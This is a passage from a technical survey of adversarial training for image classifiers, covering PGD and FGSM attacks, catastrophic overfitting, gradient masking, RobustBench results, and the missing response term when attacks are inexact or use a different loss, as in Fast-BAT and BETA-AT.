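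The runs ended at different perturbations. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set would be, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point.

The loss surface has many separate peaks of nearly equal height, and a single PGD run gives about the same loss as the best of many. This is good evidence that PGD estimates the value of φ well, at least among the peaks it can reach. It is weaker evidence about the gradient of φ, which jumps where the worst attack switches between perturbations, as Liu, Salzmann and colleagues show in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*.

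Random restarts also cannot rule out a higher peak that few starting points lead to. If a share p of the allowed set leads there, all 100,000 runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which is about 37% when p is one in 100,000. The share could easily be far smaller, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a region half as wide as the allowed set along each of them fills 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the set's volume.

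Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, but they conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients would find significantly higher ones than PGD does. They compare this to cryptography, where a system need only resist adversaries with limited computing power. Resisting gradient-based attacks may be enough for security, but it is a weaker guarantee than resisting the worst case, as the min-max formula requires.

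### Robust accuracy since 2017

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD were a large advance at the time. At ε = 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under a 40-step PGD attack and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The same network design with ordinary training scored 6.4% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, their network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps.

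Longer searches kept lowering the accuracy, so each of these figures is only an upper bound on the share of images that withstand every allowed perturbation. But the CIFAR-10 bound has held up well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients. It lists a CIFAR-10 model from the same paper at 44.04% accuracy, less than two points below the original figure.

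By 2025 the best results at this perturbation size were close to 75%. Bartoldson and colleagues hold the top place on RobustBench with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model first. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) reached 72.03% in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, with a smaller network than Wu, Song and colleagues used.

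Most of the gain came from more training data, larger networks and longer training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues found that one network had a robust accuracy of 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on real images alone, and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In their main experiments, a larger network and five times as many passes through the data together added 3.7 points under AutoAttack. Huang, Chen and Lin gained 0.7 points by also training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model.

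All three groups still trained with ten-step PGD, only three steps more than the attack used in 2017. Little of the improvement therefore came from solving the inner maximization better.

Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones and found that the ten most robust were on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

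More computation alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robustness from model size, data and data quality, and these level off near 90%. In a small study, people also reached only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. For those images, the allowed set is too large, and φ penalizes the model for a sensible answer.

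### When the attack is too weak

For any perturbation δ̂ that an attack finds,

f(θ, δ̂) ≤ φ(θ).

Training can therefore reduce the measured loss f(θ, δ̂) either by lowering φ or by making the attack worse at finding the maximum, which widens the gap between f(θ, δ̂) and φ. The second way is easier when the attack is weaker.

Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. The network had learned to recognize FGSM's perturbations because FGSM produces such a restricted set of them.

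An example shows how both scores are possible. Suppose the loss on the line from the clean image to the FGSM image is 12t(1 − t), where t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is the FGSM image. The slope at the clean image is positive, so FGSM takes its full step and reaches t = 1, where the loss is zero. Halfway along the line the loss is 3, which for the usual classification loss means the model gives the correct label a probability of 5%. A PGD attack that moves along this line in steps of 0.25 reaches the halfway point and stops there.

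#### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step attacks still appeal because training with them takes much less compute. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed that FGSM can train a robust network if it starts from a random perturbation and the step size is chosen carefully. RobustBench lists their model at 43.21% robust accuracy, close to the figure for the model from Mądry and colleagues.

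During this kind of training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to nearly 0% while accuracy under FGSM rapidly rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The model overfits to one type of attack rather than to the training images, so its accuracy on new clean images doesn't necessarily fall.

The collapse is more likely with larger perturbations, because the loss is then further from linear across the allowed set. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for FGSM training at several perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10. The network trained at ε = 2/255 had 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. The one trained at 12/255 had 0.00%, though it still classified 80.23% of clean images correctly.

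The attack's step size matters too. Huang, Fan and colleagues trained networks at ε = 8/255 with one-step attacks from random starts. A step of 14/255 caused catastrophic overfitting, but a step of 10/255 did not. The loss surface became distorted first around the images with the largest input gradients, where the loss was highest in the middle of the allowed range, as in the example above. Smaller steps reduce this risk but weaken the attack.

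Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed a remedy in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They added a penalty to the training loss:

E[1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is a random perturbation from the allowed set, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the input gradient points the same way everywhere in the set, and a single step is then accurate. But training now minimizes the loss plus the penalty instead of the loss alone, and Huang, Fan and colleagues put the training time at five times that of ordinary training.

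Their solution gives each image its own step size, set from a running average of that image's past gradient sizes, with smaller steps for larger gradients. The average step was 10.8/255, larger than the fixed step of 8/255 they compared it with, and no collapse occurred. The running averages give the adversary a small amount of state, so the attack no longer depends on the current model alone.

#### Gradient masking

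Catastrophic overfitting is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack although harmful perturbations still exist. One symptom is that attacks transferred from another model work better than attacks computed from the model's own gradients. For example, the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.1% accuracy on FGSM examples made from its own gradients, but 53.7% on FGSM examples made from an ordinarily trained network. In this case, a few PGD steps were enough to find harmful perturbations despite the masking.

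Other models can hide their weaknesses from stronger attacks as well. RobustBench records several whose AutoAttack score later turned out to be too high:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the 73.71% model | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD variants with an approximate gradient for the added operation |
| MeanSparse, added to a 71.07% model | 72.08% | 68.94% | The same |
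| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Attacks copied from another model |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | A further PGD variant and 30 restarts of an attack without gradients |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. Both models initially scored higher with it, but their corrected scores were higher without it. The uncorrected scores are still in use, and Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first at 75.28%.

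Masking during training is harder to notice, because the training loss is computed with the same attack that the masking weakens. In a network trained on FGSM, the training loss can fall while the worst-case loss φ stays high. Mądry and colleagues present the steady fall of their training loss as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem, but the better evidence for their PGD-trained networks is that accuracy held up under longer attacks and, years later, under AutoAttack.

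### How close an attack is to a maximum

Comparing losses does not reveal whether an attack has converged, since the highest possible loss differs from image to image. Wang and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the gradient at the perturbation in question, which they call the first-order stationary condition. For an attack δ with input gradient g, it is

c(δ) = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ) · g = ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g

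where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. This is the largest further increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts anywhere in the allowed set. It is never negative, and smaller values mean better convergence.

For two pixels with ε = 8, δ = (8, 2) and g = (0.3, −0.1), the first pixel is already at the limit its gradient points to. Moving the second down 10 units to −8 would raise the loss by about 1. The formula gives the same answer, 8 × 0.4 − (2.4 − 0.2) = 1. The value is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at the limit its gradient points to, or when the gradient is zero.

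Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different PGD step sizes. The final networks differed in robustness, but the distributions of the loss on their training attacks were almost identical. The distributions of c did differ, and the most robust networks had values closest to zero.

Well-converged attacks were less useful early in training, however. Using FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, or passes through the data, improved final robustness. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped PGD once c fell below a threshold, which they gradually lowered to zero. On the wide network design that Mądry and colleagues used, this raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.8% to 48.70%, though clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.03%. Under this schedule, the update depends on the epoch as well as the model's parameters, so the objective is not fixed until the threshold stops changing.

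#### The convergence bound

Wang and colleagues also proved a bound on how close training gets to a stationary point of φ, where its gradient is zero. If every attack satisfies c(δ) ≤ c, then after T steps with a suitable step size,

average of E‖∇φ(θ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LD/T) + 2M²c/μ

The average is over the T steps. D is the initial value of φ minus its lowest possible value, σ measures the noise from sampling batches, and L bounds how fast the gradient of φ can change. M bounds how fast the model's gradient changes with the attack, and μ is the smallest downward curvature of the loss as a function of the attack.

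The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not, because it reflects the error from training on δ instead of the true worst attack δ*. If the loss curves downward in δ by at least μ, then μ‖δ − δ*‖² ≤ c, so δ is close to δ* when c is small. The squared error in the model's gradient is then at most M²c/μ. Halving c halves the second term, which is zero when the attacks are exact.

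The weak point is Wang and colleagues' assumption about μ, which requires the loss to be strongly concave in the attack throughout the allowed set and so to have only one maximum. The restart experiments found many maxima, with lower loss between them. The bound shows how attack quality would affect training if the inner problem had a single maximum, but it does not describe the networks in those experiments.

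#### What the test cannot detect

Without strong concavity, c = 0 does not mean that the attack is the worst one. Suppose there is one pixel, δ can range from −1 to 1, and the loss is 1 + 0.5δ + δ².

| Perturbation | Loss | Gradient | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| δ = −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| δ = −0.25 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

All three points pass the test perfectly, but only the first is the true maximum. The second is a lower peak and the third is the minimum. With small steps, PGD ends at the lower peak whenever it starts below −0.25, which happens in 37.5% of random starts. Restarts would soon find the higher peak here, but not if it occupied a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

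No test that uses only the gradient at the point the attack found can do better, because a higher peak can exist elsewhere without affecting that gradient. Gradient masking makes the problem worse. If a model's loss is almost flat around an image, c is close to zero even for the unperturbed image.

Ruling out a higher loss than the attack found requires a proof that covers the whole set of allowed perturbations. RobustBench includes one model with such a proof. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and the leaderboard gives no comparable lower bound for the top-ranked models.

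## What training descends when the attack is inexact or has a different loss

An attack that falls short of the maximum can still leave the model with a fixed objective. Suppose a rule A turns the current parameters into a perturbation, δ = A(θ), and uses nothing from earlier steps. PGD with a set number of steps from a set starting point is such a rule. The loss under the attack,

F(θ) = f(θ, A(θ)),

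then depends on θ alone, as φ does. But training does not necessarily descend F, because every update holds the attack fixed.

### The response term

The chain rule splits the gradient of F in the same way as the slope of φ:

∇F(θ) = ∇θf(θ, δ) + J(θ)ᵀ ∇δf(θ, δ), with δ = A(θ)

J(θ) is the matrix of derivatives of δ with respect to the parameters. The first part is the direct gradient, which training uses, and the second is the response term.

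Each entry of δ contributes to the response term the product of how fast the loss rises with that entry and how fast the entry changes with θ. At an exact maximum of the same loss, all these products are zero.

With an inexact attack, perturbation entries that the loss pushes against their limits still contribute nothing to the response term, because a small change in θ does not move them. For entries between their limits, the loss may still have a slope when the attack stops, which can make the response term nonzero. An attack that maximizes a different loss can have the same effect even if its search is perfect, because the model's loss may still have a slope where the attack's loss is flat.

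### Two one-step attacks

How much the missing term matters depends on the loss. Suppose first that the loss is linear in the attack:

f(θ, δ) = f₀(θ) + g(θ)·δ

Here f₀ is the loss on clean inputs and g is the gradient with respect to the attack. Let the attack take one plain gradient step from zero, without the sign, so that δ = αg(θ), and let the limits on δ be too wide to matter. Substituting this δ gives the loss under the attack:

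F = f₀ + α‖g‖²

The model's update freezes δ before differentiating. Its direct gradient is ∇f₀ + Gᵀδ, where G is the matrix of derivatives of g. With δ = αg this equals ∇f₀ + αGᵀg, which is the gradient of

f₀ + (α/2)‖g‖².

Adding the response term, another αGᵀg, would give the gradient of F. Without it, training descends a fixed objective with only half the measured loss's penalty on g.

The function that training descends and the loss under the attack can have different minima. With a single parameter θ, f₀ = (θ − 3)²/2, g = θ and α = 1, training settles at θ = 1.5, where the loss under the attack is 3.375. That loss is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 3. As θ moved from 1 to 1.5, the logged loss under the attack would rise slightly, even though every update was a correct descent step on the other function.

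Adding a curved term to the loss can remove the objective altogether. Let the model have two parameters, a and b, and let

f = aδ + bδ².

At δ = 0 the slope in δ is a, so a one-step attack gives δ = αa. The direct gradient (δ, δ²) is then (αa, α²a²). If this were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to b would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to a, since both would be the same mixed second derivative. These derivatives are 0 and 2α²a. Their difference, the curl, is nonzero whenever a is, so no smooth function has these updates as its gradient.

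We can confirm this by adding up the slopes around the rectangle where a runs from 1 to 2 and b from 0 to 1. The two sides along which a changes cancel because the first component does not depend on b. The side a = 2 contributes 4α², and the return along a = 1 contributes −α². The total is 3α², but any true gradient would give zero.

The loss under the attack is a fixed function, F = αa² + α²a²b, with gradient (2αa + 2α²ab, α²a²). The updates leave out the response term, which contributes αa + 2α²ab to the first component, and so they do not follow the gradient of F or of any other function. With small steps, they still converge without cycling, as a shrinks by a constant factor each time and b settles at a value that depends on where training began.

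The curl is proportional to α², while the update is proportional to α. For a smooth loss and a short gradient step from zero, the direct gradient matches the gradient of f₀ + (α/2)‖g‖², with an error of order α², where g is now the slope in δ at the clean input. Training against such an attack therefore approximately descends a fixed objective, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

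### Sign steps and random starts

Most attacks in practice use the sign of the gradient. In the linear example, a sign step of size ε gives the largest loss that a limit of ε on each entry allows, f₀ + ε‖g‖₁, so the attack is exact and the response term is zero. For other losses, the response term of a sign attack is zero even if the attack is inexact, because the sign of a number stays the same until the number crosses zero, so small changes in θ leave the attack unchanged.

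When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they noted that training on its examples cannot account for how the attack changes with the model's parameters, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They also tried differentiable attacks, including small rotations and the addition of a scaled gradient, for which training can account for this change. These attacks regularized the network much less well, which they suggested may be because such examples are easier to resist.

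When a sign does flip, the attack jumps to a new perturbation, and the loss under it can jump too. The direct gradient does not register these jumps. Random starts make the omission visible. Take one pixel with δ between −1 and 1 and the loss

f = 1 + θδ + δ²,

where θ lies between −2 and 2. The slope in δ is positive above δ = −θ/2 and negative below it. PGD with small sign steps therefore ends at 1 from a start above that point and at −1 from a start below it. If the starts are uniformly random, the attack ends at 1 with probability 1/2 + θ/4, and the average final δ is θ/2.

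The direct gradient is δ, so the expected update follows θ/2, the slope of θ²/4. The average loss under the attack is 2 + θ²/2, with slope θ. The response term for each individual start is zero at almost every θ, but the expected update is still only half the slope of the average loss because it omits the effect of some starts moving from one peak to the other as θ changes. The worst-case loss is 2 + |θ|. At θ = 0.5, the expected update follows a slope of 0.25, while the average loss under the attack has slope 0.5 and the worst-case loss has slope 1.

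### Putting the response term back

Hamm and Mehra derived a penalty that does the work of the response term. Their attack moves each image x to z = x + η∇ₓL(θ, x, y), one plain gradient step of size η. Differentiating the average loss at the perturbed images, and letting z depend on θ, gives the direct gradient plus

(η/N) Σ (∂²L/∂θ∂x)(∂L/∂z),

where the sum runs over the N images. This is the derivative of half a squared gradient, so Hamm and Mehra replaced the two terms by the gradient of a single expression, computed with z frozen:

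f(θ, z) + (η/2N) Σ ‖∂L/∂z‖²

The added term penalizes sensitivity to the input. Training with it lowers the loss on the attacked images and also flattens the loss around them, so an attacker can raise the loss less by changing the input. In the linear example, the penalty is (α/2)‖g‖², exactly the half that plain training leaves out. On MNIST, Hamm and Mehra found training with the penalty somewhat more robust overall than the same training without it.

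The equivalence is exact only when the loss is linear in the attack. The true response term combines a mixed derivative at the clean image with a slope at the attacked one, whereas the penalty takes both at the attacked image. In the example with aδ + bδ², the true response term has no component in b, but the penalty does. Hamm and Mehra also generated their attacks with FGSM, which uses the sign of the gradient, but derived the response term for an attack without the sign.

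They applied the same idea to an attacker with its own parameters w, which takes a step of size σ up the gradient of the loss. The penalty becomes (σ/2)‖∂f/∂w‖². Their pseudocode evaluates both the loss and the penalty at w from before the latest step, and leaves the penalty's weight as a free parameter. At that value of w, the penalty must be doubled to σ‖∂f/∂w‖² for the loss plus the penalty to match the loss after the attacker's step to first order. With the original weight, training only reproduces what plain training against the updated attacker would do.

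#### Unrolling

A more general method differentiates through the attack itself. In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) write each attack step as δₖ = δₖ₋₁ + Δ(δₖ₋₁, θ) and track how the perturbation depends on the parameters:

dδₖ/dθ = dδₖ₋₁/dθ + ∂Δ/∂θ + (∂Δ/∂δ)(dδₖ₋₁/dθ)

The second term on the right is the direct effect of θ on the current step. The third is its effect through the earlier steps. For f = aδ + bδ² with a = b = 1 and α = 0.1, two steps give δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0.22. δ₁ changes with a at rate 0.1 and does not depend on b. By the recursion, δ₂ changes with a at rate 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 and with b at rate 0.02. Multiplying these two rates by the slope of the loss at δ₂ gives the response term.

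The result is the gradient of F for the attack as actually run, wherever the steps are differentiable. Zuo and colleagues used it to train language models, with small perturbations to the vectors that represent words. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, their method scored 32.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 31.6 for the best competing adversarial method and 30.3 for ordinary training. These gains are weak evidence about whether the response term helps against attacks, because the aim was better accuracy on clean text, which Zuo and colleagues stress is different from robustness.

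Unrolling stores every step of the attack, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Implicit differentiation avoids this by using only the end point. If A(θ) is an interior maximum of some function h(θ, δ), the slope of h in δ stays zero as θ changes, and solving that condition for the change in δ gives

J = −(∇²δδh)⁻¹ ∇²δθh.

When h is the model's own loss, this J is multiplied by a slope of zero, so it adds nothing. When the search has stopped early, the formula describes a point the attack never reached. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) found that this mismatch weakened attacks in a related setting, where classifiers solve an optimization problem for each input. Attacks built with implicit gradients did worse there than attacks that unrolled the truncated procedure.

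#### Fast-BAT

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied implicit differentiation to one-step training in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*. In a bilevel problem, an outer minimization depends on the solution of an inner problem, and the two may have different objectives. The paper shows that the one-step method of Wong, Rice and Kolter exactly solves a simplified inner problem, which is to maximize a linear function built from the signs of the gradient, minus a quadratic penalty for moving away from the random start.

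Their own method, Fast-BAT, replaces the signs with the gradient itself. From a starting point z, the attack is

δ = clip(z + (1/λ)∇δf(θ, z)),

where λ sets the charge for moving. Clipping has a corner at each limit, so Zhang and colleagues derived the response from the optimality conditions of the constrained problem instead of the ordinary chain rule. Every entry at a limit has a response of zero. Every other entry responds at 1/λ times the rate at which the gradient in that entry changes with θ. This uses the approximation that the loss has no curvature in δ. Including the curvature changed accuracy under PGD only from 48.83% to 49.13% and took about a third more time.

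The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network trained and tested at the same perturbation size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed the gradient alignment penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| One sign step with gradient alignment | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% |
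| Two-step PGD | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |

Fast-BAT was the most robust at both sizes. It took 61.4 seconds per epoch, compared with 23.1 for the one-step method and 75.3 with gradient alignment.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the response term. Zhang and colleagues give the direct gradient and the response term separate learning rates, whereas the gradient of F would weight them equally. With their settings at 8/255, the response term has about 0.5% of its full weight, so the updates in these experiments are much closer to the direct gradient than to ∇F. The formula also treats the starting point z as fixed, although z comes from a preliminary gradient step that depends on θ. Finally, Fast-BAT changes the attack as well as the update. Zhang and colleagues do report that a suitable weight on the response term helps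 to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and they prove convergence to a stationary point or its neighbourhood under assumptions about the bias of the gradient.

#### Attacks that cannot be differentiated

The designer cannot differentiate through some attackers, such as a black-box program that only returns perturbed images. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method changes one model parameter slightly, runs the attacker again, and divides the change in the attack by the change in the parameter. This gives one column of J, which the method combines with the known gradients of the model's loss.

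They report competitive results on adversarial training, among other tasks. Each full update requires one run of the attacker per parameter, so a network with a million parameters would need a million runs. Changing all the parameters at once would need only one extra run, but as Qiu and colleagues explain, it shows the response in a single direction instead of the whole vector.

#### When the response term does harm

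Descending F is a poor goal if the attack is poor. In the example f = aδ + bδ² with a = 1, b = −3 and α = 0.5, the loss is highest at δ = 1/6, but the one-step attack overshoots to δ = 0.5, where the loss is lower than with no attack. The table compares one model step of size 0.1 with and without the response term.

| | a | b | Loss under the attack | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | −3 | −0.250 | 0.083 |
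| Direct gradient only | 0.95 | −3.025 | −0.231 | 0.075 |
| With the response term | 1.05 | −3.025 | −0.283 | 0.091 |

With the response term, the step lowers the loss under the attack but raises the worst-case loss, because it increases a and makes the attack overshoot further. The direct gradient leaves out this effect and happens to lower φ. Including the response term makes the measured loss the actual training objective, which the model can then lower by making the attack less effective. Weak attacks already encourage this kind of gradient masking, and the response term adds a gradient that directly favors it.

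### Attackers with a different loss

In the cases so far, the attacker tried to maximize the same loss that the model was trained to minimize, but searched badly. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2024), Robey, Latorre and colleagues argue that the attacker and the model should have different losses from the start. They begin from the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot work with a function that only takes two values, so adversarial training usually substitutes the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Up to a constant factor, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error.

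Raising an upper bound on the error need not increase the error, although lowering the bound is a sound way to reduce it. Suppose there are ten classes and one attack leaves the correct class at 11%, one other class at 9% and the rest at 10% each. The model still answers correctly, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another attack leaves the correct class at 49% and one wrong class at 51%, so the model answers incorrectly, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first attack, even though only the second causes an error.

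This can happen even in a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues give an example with three classes, whose scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the perturbation may have length up to 0.8.

| Attack | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | Correct |
| Largest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
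| Largest margin | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The margin in the last row is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. A positive margin means a misclassification, so an attack that finds the largest margin over all wrong classes finds an error whenever one exists.

For every perturbation, the error is at most the cross-entropy divided by log 2 (about 0.69), so the worst-case error is at most φ/log 2, where φ is the worst-case cross-entropy. A model with a small φ is therefore robust, even if the attack that maximizes the cross-entropy causes no misclassification. Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that training on cross-entropy attacks voids all guarantees of robustness. The guarantee is loose when φ is large, however, and the margin attack gives a tighter one.

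The argument is stronger for testing, where the question is whether any harmful perturbation exists, but even there it applies to only some images. If the largest cross-entropy exceeds log K for K classes, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class has a higher one. If it is below log 2, the correct class always has more than half the probability, and no attack succeeds. With ten classes, the exact cross-entropy attack can therefore miss an error only when its loss is between 0.69 and 2.30. With two classes this range disappears, because the cross-entropy is then a monotonic function of the margin.

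#### The BETA algorithm

The proposed attack, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), searches for the largest margin one class at a time. Training with it, called BETA-AT, works as follows:

1. For each wrong class j, start from a random perturbation and take several gradient steps to raise the score of j minus the score of the correct class, returning to the allowed set after each.
2. Among the resulting perturbations, keep the one with the largest margin.
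3. Lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed image by one gradient step in θ, with the perturbation fixed.

The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker raises the margin while the model lowers the cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, again with an 18-layer network. The table gives accuracy for the checkpoint that did best on a validation set and for the last checkpoint. APGD is an improved version of PGD. The number after each training method is how many attack steps it uses.

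| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 42.66% | 1.62% | 41.56% | 0.00% |
| PGD-10 | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA-AT-5 | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT-10 | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT-20 | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT with ten steps (BETA-AT-10) is about as robust as PGD training with ten steps, but it loses less robustness later in training. In PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the learning rate is first reduced and then falls, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Under a 40-step PGD attack, robust accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points for PGD training and 0.2 for BETA-AT-10. Under APGD, it fell by only 1.7 points for PGD training, so the size of the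 effect depends on the attack used to measure it.

Robey and colleagues attribute the improvement to the attacker's new loss. But BETA also takes about nine times as many attack steps, because it runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. They acknowledge that training with BETA takes significantly more computation. Robust overfitting is also a gap between training and test images, and it can occur even when training descends its objective perfectly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive, which fits the best-checkpoint results.

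BETA is more clearly useful as a test. On nine leading models from RobustBench, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. On the best PGD-trained network in the BETA paper's own experiments, ten steps of BETA reduced accuracy to 43.64%, while 40 steps of PGD reduced it to 45.91%. Part of that difference comes from BETA's wider search, but it gives a rough idea of how many adversarial examples the cross-entropy attack missed.

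### The composite objective when the losses differ

Suppose the attacker maximizes h and the model lowers the loss f. If h has a single maximizer A(θ) for every θ, then F(θ) = f(θ, A(θ)) is again a fixed function. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives a sufficient condition, which here amounts to h being strongly concave in the attack, and notes that implicit differentiation then yields the gradient of F. When h equals f, this is the usual min-max problem and the response term vanishes. Otherwise the term generally remains, even if the attack is exact.

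When the attacker and the model have different losses, plain alternating updates can move the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the attacker maximizes h = θδ − δ²/2, which gives δ = θ, and the model's loss is f = δ² − θδ/2. Substituting δ = θ gives the composite objective F = θ²/2, which has its minimum at zero. Alternating updates hold δ fixed and use only the direct gradient, −δ/2, which equals −θ/2 at the attacker's response. A descent step therefore pushes θ away from zero. Starting from θ = 1 with step size 0.1, the model moves to 1.05 and F rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. The direct gradient omits the effect of θ on the attacker's response, which contributes 3θ/2 and would reverse the sign of the gradient.

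BETA-AT is unlikely to behave this badly, because margin and cross-entropy usually rise together. With two classes, its exact attack also maximizes the cross-entropy, so the composite objective is φ itself and the ordinary update is correct wherever the maximizer is unique. With more classes, F is at least log 2 times the worst-case error and at most φ, so it is an attractive objective. But the third step of the algorithm holds the perturbation fixed, and Robey and colleagues do not prove that the resulting updates lower F. They support the method with its formulation and test results.

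The composite objective F can also jump. Suppose that, for some θ, the attack toward class 2 produces scores of 0, 1 and 0.9, and the attack toward class 3 produces 0, −5 and 1, with the correct class listed first. The attacks tie with a margin of 1, but their cross-entropies are 1.82 and 1.32. A tiny change in θ that changes which attack has the larger margin therefore changes F by about 0.5. This cannot happen when the attack is exact and uses the same loss as training, because tied attacks then give the same loss.

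Robey and colleagues describe a smoothed variant that removes this kind of jump. It keeps the perturbation for every wrong class and averages the resulting cross-entropies, giving more weight to larger margins. The weights depend on θ, and in their pseudocode the model's gradient passes through the weights, so the variant recovers the part of the response that comes from switching between classes. But it treats each perturbation as fixed, so it leaves out the part that comes from changes in the perturbations.

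Robey and colleagues also object that Fast-BAT is not a true bilevel problem, because its attack depends on a random starting point as well as on θ. Averaging F over the starting points still gives a fixed objective that depends only on θ. The greater obstacle is that the updates in both Fast-BAT and BETA-AT leave out most or all of the response term, so they do not follow that objective's gradient.

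## Attacks that are reused or carried over between updates

In the training loops described so far, the model takes one small step against each attack before the adversary attacks again. Taking several steps against the same attack requires less computation per step, because most of the computation goes into finding attacks. But an attack that is the exact worst case for the current model may be harmless after the model trains on it.

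The toy game shows the extreme case. The payoff is again xy, but now both x and y must stay between −1 and 1, and each player plays a best response to the other's last move. If the model is at x = 1, the adversary plays y = 1. The model then moves to x = −1, the adversary moves to y = −1, and the model returns to x = 1, so the cycle repeats forever. Every attack exactly maximizes the loss against the current model, yet the worst-case loss, |x|, stays at 1, its highest possible value.

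Small steps against the same exact adversary bring x to within one step of zero. Now suppose the model takes k steps of size η before the adversary recomputes its attack. The payoff is linear in x, so these k steps equal one step of size kη, and the model can only get within kη of the minimum. With η = 0.1 and k = 5, a model at 0.3 moves to −0.2 and then back to 0.3.

If one full round of replies counts as an update, each model depends only on the previous one. But the updates cannot descend any function of x, because the model returns to its starting point every two rounds.

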